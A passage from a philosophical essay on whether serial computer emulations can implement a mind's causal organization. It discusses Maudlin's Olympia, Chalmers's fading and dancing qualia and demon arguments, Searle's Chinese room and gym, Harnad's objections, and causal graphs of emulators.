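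Maudlin then asks how little a machine can do and still run the program. He begins with an ordinary Turing machine called Klara, whose tape is a row of water troughs. A full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. Klara visits the troughs in a set order on any given run, so Maudlin rearranges them in that order and gives Klara a map of the changes. Where Klara would return to an earlier trough, he adds a second trough and joins the two with a pipe so they fill and drain together. Klara still runs the same program, but its head now moves steadily to the right.

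For this one run, a much simpler machine, Olympia, can make the same changes to the tape. An arm travels along the row of troughs, filling some from a hose and draining others. It makes the same movements whatever the troughs contain, so a computational theory implies that the arm alone has no experience.

Copies of Klara supply the missing counterfactuals. One stands beside each trough, set to the state the program would have reached by then, with a block of wood jamming its gears. A chain connects the block to a float in the trough, and a latch holds the float until the arm passes. If the trough holds what it should at that step, the float stays still when the latch opens. Otherwise the float rises or falls, the chain pulls out the block, the arm stops, and that copy of Klara takes over. Olympia now handles every tape as the program requires, so it counts as running the program.

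On the original tape, however, no float moves and no gear turns, and the arm does exactly what it did before. The computational theory implies that Olympia has the experience with the extra machinery but not without it. The supervenience thesis implies that idle machinery cannot make this difference. Maudlin keeps the supervenience thesis and concludes that running a program is not sufficient for experience.

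Much smaller changes produce the same conflict. Suppose someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each copy of Klara, where it touches nothing. If the wooden block came out, the metal would jam the gears again, so Olympia no longer has the right counterfactuals. Or suppose the chains slowly rust until they would snap if anything pulled them. Neither change affects what happens during the run, yet the theory implies that Olympia's toothache has stopped.

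Maudlin uses a pinball machine to answer the possible reply that a difference in counterfactuals is itself a difference in physical activity. Removing pins that the ball never comes near changes the path it would take after some other shot, but doesn't change the physical process along its actual path.

Maudlin objects that a computational description treats a slack chain as transmitting information merely because of what would happen if something pulled it. He allows that a silicon brain, or even a hydraulic one, might be conscious, so his argument does not rely on doubts about whether clockwork or water could support consciousness.

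Maudlin's argument depends mostly on the supervenience thesis. He supports it by pointing out that stimulating particular areas of the brain produces pains and visual experiences at the time, and that types of mental activity correlate with types of brain activity. This evidence shows that activity matters, but the brains also had working connections, so it doesn't establish whether a brain with the same activity and different dispositions would have the same experience. To argue that it would, Maudlin relies on the intuition that cutting a connection between neurons that are not firing could not end an experience. Many people share this intuition, but no experiment has tested it.

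### From a full emulator to a recording

Olympia is contrived, but common ways of speeding up a program gradually make the program more like it. Suppose the network has just gone from 110 to 100 and will go to 001 next. The following table compares five serial machines at this point. The third column shows what happens if someone sets B to 1 before the next update, which makes the current state 110 and the correct next state 100.

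| Machine | What it does in the sweep from 100 | Result if B is set to 1 first | Transitions that hold as strong conditionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full emulator | Computes all three units and copies the results | 100 | All eight |
| Emulator that skips units | Computes A and C, and reuses the old result for B | 100 | All eight, if it detects every change |
| Emulator with a cache | Looks up 100 and copies the stored result | 100 | All eight, if the stored results are correct |
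| Recording with an emulator on standby | Checks for 100 and copies 001 from a tape | 100 | All eight, if the standby emulator works |
| Recording alone | Copies 001 from a tape | 001 | None |

The second machine stores the inputs it last used for each unit and recomputes a unit only if those inputs have changed. A and C have the same values in 100 as in 110, so the machine skips B and leaves the earlier result in B\*. Setting B to 1 by hand restores all the inputs from the previous sweep. The machine then skips all three computations, copies the old results from the starred cells, and correctly produces 100.

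For rules as simple as these, comparing the inputs takes about as much work as computing the result. Event-driven programs avoid the comparison by setting a flag whenever the processor changes a cell, and recomputing only the units that read a flagged cell. When the network rests at 000, such a program recomputes nothing. But if someone then switches A on by hand, no flag is set, and the program never recomputes C, which should come on. The cells hold 100, but the transition to 001 doesn't happen. A defender can limit the mapping to states in which the flags are correct, much as the mapping for the full emulator applies only when the counter is at 1.

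Skipping also changes which events cause which. In the full emulator, the present values of A and C produce B's next value. In the emulator that skips B, an earlier computation produced that value, and the emulator uses the present values of A and C only to confirm that the value is still correct.

A cache stores results that a program has already computed. The third machine has run from 010 before, so its cache holds six of the eight lines of the table, including the line for 110. If someone puts the machine in 000 or 011, it computes the result and adds it to the cache. The cells still control what happens, because their contents determine which entry the processor reads. However, a lookup by joint state uses B's own value to find B's next value, and the network's rule for B uses only A and C. A separate cache for each unit, indexed by that unit's inputs, would avoid this extra dependence.

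A full cache resembles a giant lookup table. Chalmers finds it troubling that even an infinite table listing an output for every series of inputs might be as conscious as a person. A cached emulator is less extreme because it keeps a cell for each unit, and the cells' contents at one step affect their contents at the next.

The fourth machine is a small version of Olympia. Its tape lists the states from an earlier run. At the start of each sweep, the machine compares the cells with the state listed for that moment. If they match, it copies the next state from the tape; if they differ, it starts a full emulator. If the cells hold 110, the emulator takes over and gives 100. As long as the run goes as recorded, the emulator executes no instructions, and removing its fuse would not affect the run.

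Without a comparison or an emulator, the tape puts 001 in the cells at this point whether they held 100 or 110. One sweep later it puts 100 there, again regardless of what they held. Even the two transitions on the tape therefore fail as strong conditionals. For example, if the cells hold 100 when the tape is about to supply 100, they stay at 100.

The number of computations per sweep falls from three in the first machine to none in the fourth, but all eight transitions still hold. They fail if someone disables the standby emulator, even though it was idle. Whether a machine meets Chalmers's definition can therefore change without any change in the machine's activity.

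### Where else to draw the line

Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, holds that a machine computes only if its input is an active cause of what it does. Olympia's input does not meet this condition, so Olympia does not compute, and a computational theory need not credit it with experience. If the contents of the cells count as the input, the full emulator meets the condition, because the processor fetches them and its circuits respond to them. The cached emulator also meets it, because the contents select the entry. In the standby machine, the cells affect the comparison but do not help produce the values on the tape.

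Even Olympia's tape has some influence. When a latch opens, the water in a full trough holds up the float, which prevents a copy of Klara from starting. Counting this steady push as an active cause would not solve Maudlin's puzzle, because the water pushes in the same way when the thin pieces of metal are in place and the copies of Klara can no longer run.

In *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness*, Muhlestein calls the property the arm lacks "counterfactual sensitivity." A system has it fully only if all its components can operate as designed with any valid input. A brain with a few dead neurons would not meet that standard, so a theory of human experience could require only a degree of sensitivity. The same paper describes a case that is awkward for Barnes, in which the cells of a cellular automaton signal by light and a projector adds more light. Each cell samples its input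 only after the light from both sources has mixed. Photons of the same wavelength are identical, so there is no fact about which source set the cell's state, and therefore no clear answer about which was the active cause.

Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, accuses Maudlin of confusing an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations. A computationalist can use this distinction to separate Klara from Olympia. They produce the same results for every tape, but on the original tape Klara works through the program while Olympia moves an arm along a row. The distinction also creates a difficulty for strong conditionals. A copy of Klara with a jammed gear that this run never uses performs the same actual computation as an intact copy, although it would respond differently to other tapes.

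Another possibility is to look for the right dispositions inside the active parts. On Klein's (2008) account in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the implementing material, so a machine needs no extra structure to compute. A circuit that computes A AND C is responding to its inputs even when the answer is 0. Olympia's arm has no such disposition, and placing jammed machinery beside it does not give it one. Like Barnes's condition, this account distinguishes the full emulator from the standby machine.

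Gary Bartlett has argued that Klein's proposal does not rescue computational theories of experience. One difficulty is that working parts have idle parts of their own. Suppose the AND circuit has two switches in a row, one controlled by A and the other by C, so that current reaches its output only if both close. While the network alternates between 100 and 001, A and C are never on together. Cutting the wire beyond the second switch would therefore change nothing in the run except a little stray charge. But the circuit would lose its disposition to switch B on, so the puzzle about the jammed gears also arises within a single circuit.

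### Whether counterfactuals can count

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton, meaning the sequence of states the automaton goes through as it runs one program on one input. This is weaker than Putnam's claim that every open system implements every automaton, which Bishop does not defend. Chrisley (2006), in *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, presents Bishop's argument as a dilemma. If computation involves little or no causation, it depends too much on an observer's interpretation to explain consciousness. If it requires strong causal conditions, experience has to depend on what would have happened in other circumstances, which Bishop denies is possible.

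Chalmers can accept the weaker claim, because he already agrees that a rock can be made to match a sequence of states. The second half of the dilemma is harder for him. An emulator that starts at 100 uses two lines of its table, and someone could delete the other six one at a time. If no deletion affects experience, the sequence of states alone is enough for experience, and a rock can supply that sequence. If a deletion does affect experience, an instruction the machine never executes has made the difference. Three units presumably have no experience to lose, but someone could make the same kind of deletions in an emulated brain.

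A defender of strong conditionals can say that the experience would fade as the deletions removed more of the organization. The defender then doesn't have to name one instruction whose deletion would end the experience, but the experience would still change while the activity stayed the same. Anyone who accepts Maudlin's supervenience thesis will reject such a change. Anyone who rejects the thesis has no further reason here to think the change impossible, so the deletions illustrate the disagreement but do not settle it.

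Chalmers thinks cognition requires at least the ability to function in more than one way. This is easier to accept for intelligence than for pain, since people call someone intelligent partly because of what the person could do. Maudlin agrees that intelligence is more dispositional than pain, but he thinks the puzzle still arises when someone uses intelligence to solve a particular problem. Putting the pieces of metal in the gears would make Olympia's problem solving unintelligent, even though it would reach the same solution by the same movements.

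Chalmers suggests requiring a uniform mechanism, which would exclude Olympia and the standby machine because both use one mechanism for the expected run and another for everything else. But a cached emulator also uses two, since it computes a result the first time and looks it up later. Ordinary processors keep recently used values in a small, fast memory and fetch others from a slower one, so a strict rule could exclude most computers. The requirement would not help with the cut wire either, because the circuit for B has the same mechanism throughout.

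### Replaying a brain's activity

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, apply a similar test to neurons. They imagine recording every action potential, the electrical pulse by which a neuron signals, while a participant sees a green light and presses a button. They then replay the recording with a voltage clamp, an amplifier that injects whatever current is needed to hold a cell at a chosen voltage. Each neuron fires as before, and the participant presses the button again. Next, they use light to block all the synapses, and then surgeons separate the visual cortex from the rest of the brain. The firing stays the same because the replay continues throughout.

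If firing alone causes the experience of green, the experience should survive every step and any further surgery, even surgery that scattered the neurons across the world. Gidon and colleagues use this implication to challenge the idea that action potentials cause consciousness. They think a conscious replay does not necessarily conflict with functionalist theories such as global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely.

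But Chalmers's kind of functionalism does conflict with it, at the first step. The clamp overrides all other influences on a neuron's voltage, so the neurons no longer depend on one another. Maudlin had given the same answer to an earlier story by Arnold Zuboff, in which small cartridges stimulate disconnected neurons at the right times. He says the system no longer runs the same program once a neuron fires regardless of what the others do.

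In their 2025 follow-up, *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum describe a replay that rules out this response. They simulated five neurons and two input nodes. Green light activated both nodes and made all five neurons fire, while red or blue light activated one node and made only one neuron fire. They recorded the neurons' voltages under green light and replayed them with a clamp that injected current only when a neuron departed from the recording. When they replayed the recording during red light, the clamp supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired. When they replayed it during green light, the clamp injected no current, because the neurons were already following the recording.

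In that last case the neurons drove one another just as they did without the clamp, but the network could no longer respond differently to red or blue, because the clamp would have corrected it. The idle clamp therefore removes counterfactuals, whereas the idle machinery in Olympia adds them. Someone who thinks experience depends on strong conditionals must accept that switching on a clamp can change or end an experience even if the clamp never injects any current. Gidon and colleagues point out that integrated information theory has the same consequence.

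They contrast the clamp with a pair of glasses that makes every colour look green. Both can lead to the same activity, but the glasses do not change the brain's own rules. In the three-unit network, the glasses would be like always starting at 100, and the clamp would be like a device that forces the units into 001 at the next pulse, whatever state they were in.

The clamp is less idle than the jammed copies of Klara, because it measures each neuron's voltage continuously and compares it with the recording. In a living brain it would also have to inject current. Gidon and colleagues say neurons are intrinsically noisy, so a replay would have to cancel the present noise and reintroduce the recorded noise. The clamp can therefore avoid injecting current only in a system that repeats itself exactly, such as their simulation or a digital emulator.

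Whether the clamp preserves causation depends on what causation is. Suppose neuron a makes neuron b fire. With the clamp on, b would have fired even if a had been silent, so b's firing no longer depends on a's in that simple sense. Gidon and colleagues adopt a mechanistic view of causation, in which a still causes b to fire through the synapse. This is plausible, because a backup generator that never starts does not power a building's lights, even if it would have in a power cut.

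A functionalist could therefore define organization by what actually causes what, and say that neither the inactive clamp nor the hanging metal changes it. The full emulator would still qualify, and Olympia probably would not. But this definition gives up the strong conditionals that Chalmers uses to identify organization. It also makes causation by absence hard to explain. If C is on and B stays off because A is off, nothing has to pass from A to B. The natural explanation is that B would have come on if A had been on, which is another counterfactual.

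### Idle parts in parallel machines

The same puzzle arises for parallel machines. If the AND circuit with the cut wire belonged to the parallel network's unit B, the network would still alternate between 100 and 001, but from 101 it would stay at 101 instead of going to 111. One of Maudlin's examples concerns a brain, whose parts certainly work in parallel. Researchers record exactly the same firing on two occasions, but between the recordings someone severs a synapse that plays no part in the firing on either occasion. A theory based on strong conditionals has to allow that the person was conscious only the first time.

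In one respect, a full serial emulator has less idle machinery than a parallel network. The parallel network has a separate circuit for each unit, and many of those circuits may never receive certain combinations of inputs during a run. The emulator's single processor uses the same AND circuit for every unit whose rule needs one. In a large network, some unit will usually have both inputs on, so the run exercises the circuit fully even if B never comes on.

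At any one microstep, however, most of the emulator's memory cells are idle. This idleness would count heavily against the emulator if experience depended on activity at a single instant, but Maudlin's thesis concerns activity over a period, and a full emulator reads every unit's cell during a sweep. Skipping updates weakens this reply, because the emulator may go many sweeps without accessing the cell of a unit whose inputs never change.

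A programmer can add a cache or a test for unchanged inputs to an emulator in a few lines, and it will produce the same results, perhaps sooner. Parallel hardware can use similar shortcuts, for example by having each unit work only when a signal arrives. Someone who thinks that skipped updates weaken causal organization would therefore have to examine how each machine handles unchanged inputs, whether it is serial or parallel.

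## From many neurons to one operator: the argument that experience is preserved

The tests so far compare two finished machines. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) also argues for the emulator by imagining a conscious brain changed in small steps into a system in which one operator does the work of all the neurons. If the person's experience survives every step, the final system has it too, and serial processing does not prevent a system from having a mind.

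### Demons and slips of paper

The series begins with a Chinese speaker looking at a red apple. Tiny demons replace this person's neurons one at a time. Each demon receives the signals its neuron would have received, works out the neuron's response and stimulates the neighbouring cells or demons. Eventually the skull contains billions of demons and no neurons. If the demons would not fit, Chalmers allows them to work outside the skull by radio.

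Chalmers then reduces the number of demons. A single demon takes over the work of two neighbouring demons and records the state of each neuron on a slip of paper at that neuron's location. It updates each slip according to the signals from other demons and what is written on the other slip. Further mergers leave one demon, which runs around the skull reading and rewriting billions of slips. This system is a serial emulation of the brain, with the demon as its processor and the slips as its memory cells. Chalmers credits Douglas Hofstadter with a similar series of cases, and John Haugeland with the idea of a demon running around inside a skull.

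One slip now affects another only through the demon. Chalmers holds that the relations between slips are still causal and that they match those among the original neurons. He calls the demon "a kind of causal facilitator" and says that a simple look-up table could do its job. In his view, the experience of red belongs to the system of slips, and the demon's own consciousness is irrelevant.

### Fading and dancing qualia

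Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks or a headache feels. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) gives two arguments that qualia stay the same as long as a system's fine-grained organization does. In each, he assumes the opposite and tries to derive something unbelievable. He states the arguments for neurons and silicon chips, then extends them to demons.

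In the fading argument, Chalmers supposes that the last system in such a series feels nothing. If experience vanished all at once, replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules, could switch off a whole field of experience. Chalmers knows of no fundamental law with a jump like that. If experience faded gradually instead, someone in the middle of the series, whom he calls Joe, would have only faint experiences. At a basketball game, Joe praises the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains about the noise but hears only a distant rumble. Joe reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. People's experience also fades as they fall asleep, but their judgments and abilities change with it, whereas Joe's do not.

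In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle imagines a patient in this position who knows they are going blind and wants to cry out, but hears their own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could support this new wish, because the remaining neurons do exactly what they did before and Searle would hardly say that the silicon supports it.

One can also resist the argument by denying that the middle of the series has to contain anyone like Joe. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, does this by assuming that consciousness has vague boundaries and that conscious neural activity has a particular kind of holistic structure. Chalmers has a second argument that does not depend on what the middle cases are like.

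Chalmers's dancing qualia argument supposes that a brain gives rise to an experience of red, and a copy with the same organization gives rise to blue. He divides the change from one to the other into ten steps. Ten unnoticeable changes cannot add up to the difference between red and blue, so at some step two neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences, although they differ in no more than a tenth of their parts. Surgeons then give the first system a backup circuit like the one in the second, with a switch that determines which circuit affects the rest of the brain. Each time someone flips the switch, the experience changes between red and blue. But the organization stays the same, so the person goes on talking about a red apple and does not judge that anything has changed, even while paying close attention.

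Chalmers considers this logically possible but extremely implausible in our world. He limits the replacement to about a tenth of the brain because replacing half might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare. He also notes that the molecules in our neurons change constantly. If such details affected experience, our own qualia might be changing now without our noticing.

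In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) does not find the result absurd. He thinks introspection could easily miss a real difference in experience if what reaches the front of the brain is exactly the same. The dancing argument therefore needs the premise that a rational, attentive person could notice such a large change, as well as the fact that the person reports none.

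### What changes when two demons merge

Replacing a neuron with a demon leaves its connections in place, but merging two demons removes the connections between them. With a demon for each unit of the three-unit network, all six connections still carry signals from one demon to another. When one demon takes over A and B, the two connections between those units disappear, because the demon reads one slip before rewriting the other. The four connections with C remain until the same demon takes over C as well, which leaves no connections.

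Each merger also means that one demon updates neurons in sequence, so it has to avoid the in-place program's overwriting mistake. Chalmers does not mention this, but the demon can avoid it by keeping old and new states apart, as the double-buffered emulator does, provided that C's demon waits until the slips for A and B are ready. The merged system then follows the network's rules from the start of each round.

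On Chalmers's definition, the organization is preserved because the states on the slips still depend on one another in the same way. A critic who thinks separate connections matter will reject this definition and say mergers change the organization. The dancing qualia argument cannot refute that critic, because it applies only to systems that already have the same organization.

The argument still poses a problem for the critic. Chalmers explicitly allows a backup circuit made up of one demon and its slips of paper. Suppose such a circuit can take over from part of the visual cortex and send the rest of the brain the right signals at the right times. The person will describe the apple the same way whichever circuit is in use. If merging the neurons into one demon changes the experience, the person fails to report a striking change, whether or not the organization counts as changed.

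If this consideration were decisive, it would prove too much. A backup that looked up the right output for every possible history of inputs would also send the right signals, and so would a circuit whose internal wiring differed as PQR's differs from ABC's. One could then replace the brain a tenth at a time with look-up tables and keep the experience, so the fine-grained organization inside each tenth would not matter. Chalmers can avoid this conclusion by saying that a circuit with different internal organization might contain a difference in what the person notices. When the organization is identical throughout, he sees no room for such a difference. But the critic of mergers can likewise say that the demon and its slips might contain one. The weakness of this reply is that the supposed noticing would have no effect on anything the person went on to say or do.

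The worry that our own qualia might be dancing also has less force here. When Chalmers compares neurons with silicon, he sees no principled place to draw a line except at the level of function. With mergers, the line could also be drawn at whether each unit has its own mechanism and connections. The normal replacement of molecules in a brain does not cross that line, so a critic can say that mergers alter experience without suspecting that our experiences change unnoticed all the time.

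The limit of one-tenth is easier to meet. One demon can take over a tenth of the slips at each stage, so ten stages are enough to go from a separate demon for every neuron to a single demon, and no stage changes more than a tenth of the system. A last merger between two demons that each looked after half the brain would exceed the limit, because a different demon would then update one of the halves.

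### Whether the operator has to be fast

The backup circuit must also produce its signals in time. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons. If one step of the emulation represents a thousandth of a second, a demon in charge of a tenth of them must make 10 trillion updates every second. A person who updated one slip per second would need about 3,200 years to complete one step for the whole brain, and over three million years for one second of experience. After a switch to that person, signals would reach the rest of the brain far too late, and the patient might stop in the middle of a word.

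Chalmers acknowledges that one cannot simply swap circuits that run at very different speeds. He suggests performing the experiment on a version of the whole system slowed down or sped up to match. The switch would then work, but it would compare a slow brain with an equally slow emulation, and would not show whether the slow brain has the same experience as one at normal speed. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary if speed could invert qualia when nothing else could.

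A version of the fading argument might help fill this gap. If a brain and its surroundings were slowed together, one percent at a time, the person would make the same judgments at each stage, so if experience faded, those judgments would become more and more mistaken. The surroundings have to slow down too, because a person whose brain ran at half speed in an ordinary room would lose abilities such as catching a ball. So the switch works only if the two circuits keep the same pace. Applying the result to a human operator with pencil and paper requires the further assumption that slowing everything equally does not affect experience. That assumption would be unnecessary for an extremely fast processor.

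### The Chinese room and the Chinese gym

The demon with its slips resembles the Chinese room, which Searle invented to show the opposite. His *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980) attacks what he calls strong AI, the view that an appropriately programmed computer really is a mind and not just a tool for studying minds. In the Chinese room, someone who knows no Chinese follows a program's rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and produces answers that could pass for a Chinese speaker's. The person still understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that running the program is not enough for understanding.

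Defenders of AI usually reply that the person is only one part of the system and that the whole system understands. Searle finds it implausible that a person and some pieces of paper could understand anything together. He also imagines the person memorizing the rules and symbols, which puts the whole system inside one head. Chalmers answers that this head would contain two minds with different organizations.

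Chalmers uses the demon series to get past this clash of intuitions. If every step preserves the Chinese speaker's experience, the room has that experience too, however odd it looks. Searle was surprised that a supporter of AI would appeal to a simulation of the brain's biology, since AI was supposed to do without that biology. Chalmers replies that one such case is enough to answer an argument meant to cover every program. He leaves open how many other programs could produce a mind.

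Searle already disagrees with Chalmers at the step before the mergers, when demons replace neurons. He maintains in *Can Computers Think?* that the behaviour of elements of the brain causes mental processes. The replacement keeps the pattern of signals but removes the biology, and Searle does not accept that the pattern alone can cause mental processes.

Searle introduced the Chinese gym in *Scientific American* in 1990, in response to the suggestion that parallel networks escape the Chinese room argument. He imagined a hall full of people who know no Chinese and who simultaneously do the work of a network's units and connections. Searle thought there was no more understanding in the gym than in the room. If he is right, replacing the crowd with one operator makes no difference to understanding, because the crowd had none.

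In the same issue, Paul and Patricia Churchland replied that no single neuron understands Chinese either, so the gym as a whole might understand Chinese even if no person in it does. They estimated that a gym on the scale of a human brain would need about 10¹⁴ people, roughly one for each connection between neurons. They thought it might amount to a slow and strangely built brain if it followed the brain's pathways faithfully. They agreed with Searle that the right behaviour is not enough for a mind. They had little hope for programs that manipulate symbols according to rules, and put their hopes in machines with the brain's parallel architecture instead.

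Their estimate is much more generous than the one in their 1981 criticism of a similar thought experiment, in which the population of China plays the part of a brain. They objected that the retina can receive about 10^30,000,000 different patterns of input and that each would need its own person. Chalmers points out that one person for each of the retina's roughly 10⁸ cells would be enough, since each pattern is a combination of the states of those cells. A CSA has the same advantage over an FSA.

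The Churchlands' reply supports the first half of the demon series, in which many demons work in parallel, but does not settle the second half, in which they are merged. A serial emulation can compute the same functions as a parallel network, which is enough if parallel architecture matters because of the functions it computes. But if it matters because the units act on one another along separate pathways, merging the demons could remove that interaction.

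Harnad posed this choice in 1993 by comparing three rooms. One contains a parallel network that passes for a Chinese speaker, another contains a serial computer simulating the network, and in the third Searle carries out the simulation by hand. If nothing in Searle's room understands Chinese, the serial computer should not understand it either, because it runs the same program. Anyone who still thinks the parallel network understands Chinese must then say it has some physical property the simulation lacks, in which case understanding is more than computation. Chalmers can reject the premise about Searle's room, because he thinks the system there understands Chinese even though Searle does not. The comparison is a stronger objection to the view that minds are computational and only parallel machines can have them.

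### Simulated and implemented causes

In his 2012 reply to Chalmers, Harnad disputes the idea that a computer can share the relevant causal structure. In a computer model of the solar system, nothing orbits and nothing exerts a planet's gravity. The computer's causal structure is that of electronic hardware, which obeys different equations from those of the planets. It mirrors the planets only because people can interpret its symbols as standing for them. Likewise, an artificial heart pumps blood, but a simulated one does not. Harnad thinks people overlook this difference with minds because only the thinker can observe thinking. He suspects that cognition depends on some physical dynamics that computation alone cannot supply, though not necessarily those of neurons.

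Chalmers had answered earlier versions of this objection in his 1993 essay. He argues that a simulation with the right internal dynamics reproduces any property that depends only on the pattern of interaction. A simulated hurricane is not a hurricane because wind and air are also part of what a hurricane is. Searle argues that programs are purely formal and cannot by themselves produce meaning. Chalmers replies that a recipe is purely formal too, yet following one can produce a crumbly cake. Similarly, any mind would belong to the physical system that runs the program.

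Chalmers is right that some of the causal structure in a computer is real, not just a matter of interpretation. In the three-unit emulator, changing the cell for A changes what happens to B, whether or not anyone takes the cells to represent units. Harnad is also right that having that structure does not reproduce gravity or pumping. They still disagree about whether feeling depends on a pattern of interaction or on a particular physical process, and Chalmers needs the dancing qualia argument to settle that.

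Harnad calls the dancing argument circular because Chalmers stipulates that both circuits lead to the same reports. No change in experience could ever show, even if the switch turned feeling off completely. The system would then say that it feels something in both switch positions, though this would be false in one of them. Chalmers agrees that the outcome is known in advance, but he also assumes that a rational subject who is paying attention could notice a large change in experience.

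Harnad answers that noticing itself feels like something, so a system without feeling would not notice anything in that sense. This is a good reply if the switch removes all experience, because then nobody is left to be mistaken. It is less convincing if red changes to blue, because the person still has experiences but fails to notice the difference. To defend that possibility, Harnad needs something like Schwitzgebel's view that introspection can miss large changes.

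Harnad also doubts that engineers could build the systems in the series. He thinks that sensing and movement involve most of the brain all the way through, so it may be impossible to separate a computational core that an operator could take over. Chalmers would say that if no replacement can do a neuron's job, his principle doesn't apply, because it concerns only systems with the same organization. That reply protects the principle, but it would leave a brain emulation on an ordinary processor without the principle's support.

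## Causation that passes through shared memory and a central bus

When one demon takes over from all the others, every slip of paper stays in place, but the slips are no longer connected. The memory cells in an electronic emulator aren't connected to each other either. The processor reads one cell and later writes to another over a bus, a set of shared wires that carries values and instructions between the memory and the processor.

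Logos Con Carne takes this as a reason to doubt that the emulator keeps the brain's causal topology. Neurons have relative positions and a pattern of wiring, but "memory locations have no connection with each other." According to the post, even the bits within a single location are unrelated.

In its strongest form, the objection is that the emulator's cells depend on one another without interacting. The cells for A and C never act on the cell for B. If the processor stopped, they could hold 1 indefinitely and B would stay off. The same few parts cause every change to a cell, so the machine is a hub with spokes whichever network it emulates. A functionalist could accept that every line of the network's table is true of the emulator and still maintain that causal organization depends on what makes those lines true.

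In the emulator, one unit's state depends on another's through a shared processor, bus and memory instead of a dedicated wire. Whether this mediated dependence is enough to reproduce the parallel network's causal organization depends partly on how we draw the machine's causal graph.

### Two causal graphs

The network's graph has three points and six arrows, one arrow for each wire. The emulator needs several instructions to reproduce an arrow. On a simple processor, microstep 2 (B\* := A AND C) takes four instructions. The processor loads A into register 1, loads C into register 2, combines them in its arithmetic unit with the result left in register 1, and stores that result in B\*. Microsteps 1 and 3 have the same form.

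| Arrow | What carries it in the network | What carries it in the emulator |
|---|---|---|
| B → A | Wire from B to A | Register 1 in microstep 1, then A\* |
| C → A | Wire from C to A | Register 2 in microstep 1, then A\* |
| A → B | Wire from A to B | Register 1 in microstep 2, then B\* |
| C → B | Wire from C to B | Register 2 in microstep 2, then B\* |
| A → C | Wire from A to C | Register 1 in microstep 3, then C\* |
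| B → C | Wire from B to C | Register 2 in microstep 3, then C\* |

The copying microsteps then move each result from its starred cell to the main one. The complete path from A to B is:

cell A → bus → register 1 → arithmetic unit → register 1 → bus → cell B\* → bus → register 1 → bus → cell B

A sweep takes 18 instructions, not counting the jump back to the start. During the sweep, the bus carries those instructions and 15 unit values.

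How much the two graphs differ depends on what the points stand for. If each point is a physical part, they differ greatly. Every main cell can send its value to the bus and receive one from it, so each of the three cells has a route to all three, including itself. That makes nine routes, while the network has only six arrows. The layout of the parts would allow A to affect its own next state, but A has no such effect because no instruction loads A while the processor is computing A\*.

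If each point instead represents the state of a part at one moment, the six arrows reappear. Register 1 becomes many points, one for each time it receives a value. Loading a value erases whatever the register held before, so no trace of B passes from microstep 1 into microstep 2. The paths from the old values of A, B and C to the new ones give exactly the six dependences in the table.

Chalmers describes causal topology as a dynamic counterpart to the fixed topology of a graph, and he holds that a CSA captures it perfectly. The rules of a CSA connect states at one step with states at the next, which favours the graph of moments. The critic prefers the graph of parts. Both graphs describe the emulator correctly, so the critic has to explain why the graph of moments leaves out something that matters.

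### What fails together

The objection treats several differences as one. The emulator's causal paths are longer than the network's, and they share a bus, registers and an arithmetic unit. They work only while the right program is in memory and the program counter is in the right place. One broken part may also disable all of them. The following table shows some permanent faults and the dependences each removes.

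| Fault | Machine | Dependences lost |
|---|---|---|
| The wire from B to A breaks and reads as 0 | Network | B → A |
| The instruction that loads B in microstep 1 loads C instead | Emulator | B → A |
| Unit B, or the main cell for B, sticks at 0 | Either | The four that involve B |
| The bus delivers only 0 for unit values | Emulator | All six |
| The clock stops | Either | All six |

The broken wire and the altered instruction have identical effects. A becomes (0 OR C) in the network and (C OR C) in the emulator, and both equal C. From state 010, both damaged machines go to 001 instead of 101, and they also match each other from the other seven states. The program has six instructions that load a unit's value for a computation, one for each wire, and each is stored at its own memory location. The emulator therefore has parts that can fail one at a time, but those parts are the memory cells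 that hold the program.

The bus fault has no counterpart among the network's wires. If the bus delivers 0 for every unit value and instructions arrive by a separate route, the machine reaches 000 after one sweep from any starting state. If instructions use the same wires, the program breaks down too.

The network's dependences are also partly linked. If the wire from A to B breaks and reads as 0, B becomes (0 AND C), which is always 0, so C also loses its influence on B even though its own wire is intact. All three units also share a clock and a power supply. Both machines therefore have common points of failure, but the emulator has more, and some of the emulator's carry the units' values.

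Shiller lists fragility among the features that might keep a computer from properly implementing a mind's organization. He argues that changing one bit in a program's instructions or counter is likely to disrupt the whole program, whereas making one neuron fire seldom changes a brain's large-scale activity. In the running example, a one-bit change is less disruptive than this. If B has address 2 (binary 10) and C has address 3 (binary 11), flipping one bit produces the altered instruction in the table, and five of the six dependences survive. Flipping a bit that turns a load into a jump could do far more damage.

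Shiller also compares changing a program's instructions with changing a neuron's activity. A stray spike corresponds more closely to a wrong value in one unit's memory cell, and an accurate emulation of a brain would tolerate that error as well as the brain does, because it would respond in the same way. A damaged bus is more fairly compared with damage to something the whole brain relies on, such as its blood supply.

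Engineers can remove the common fault while keeping the shared parts. If three processors, each with its own bus, run the same program, and every cell takes whatever value at least two of them send, no single bus fault removes any dependence. This emulator is therefore more robust than the network, yet all the influence of one unit on another still passes through parts that serve every unit. Someone who objects to the sharing would object to this machine too, so their objection cannot be only that the dependences fail together. Making experience depend on independent failure is also open to Maudlin's complaint about idle machinery, because a run without faults goes the same way whether or not the dependences could have failed separately.

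### Causal flow

Dung and Kersten (2024), in *Implementing artificial consciousness*, use "implementationalism" for the view that a conventional computer can fit the right computational description without meeting the physical conditions for implementing it. They say that Wanja Wiese and Karl Friston can be read as holding this view, with conditions that come from the free energy principle. Under this principle, a boundary of sensory and active states separates a self-maintaining system, such as an organism, from its surroundings. The system's internal states affect external ones only through this boundary, and they can be described as forming and revising estimates of what lies outside.

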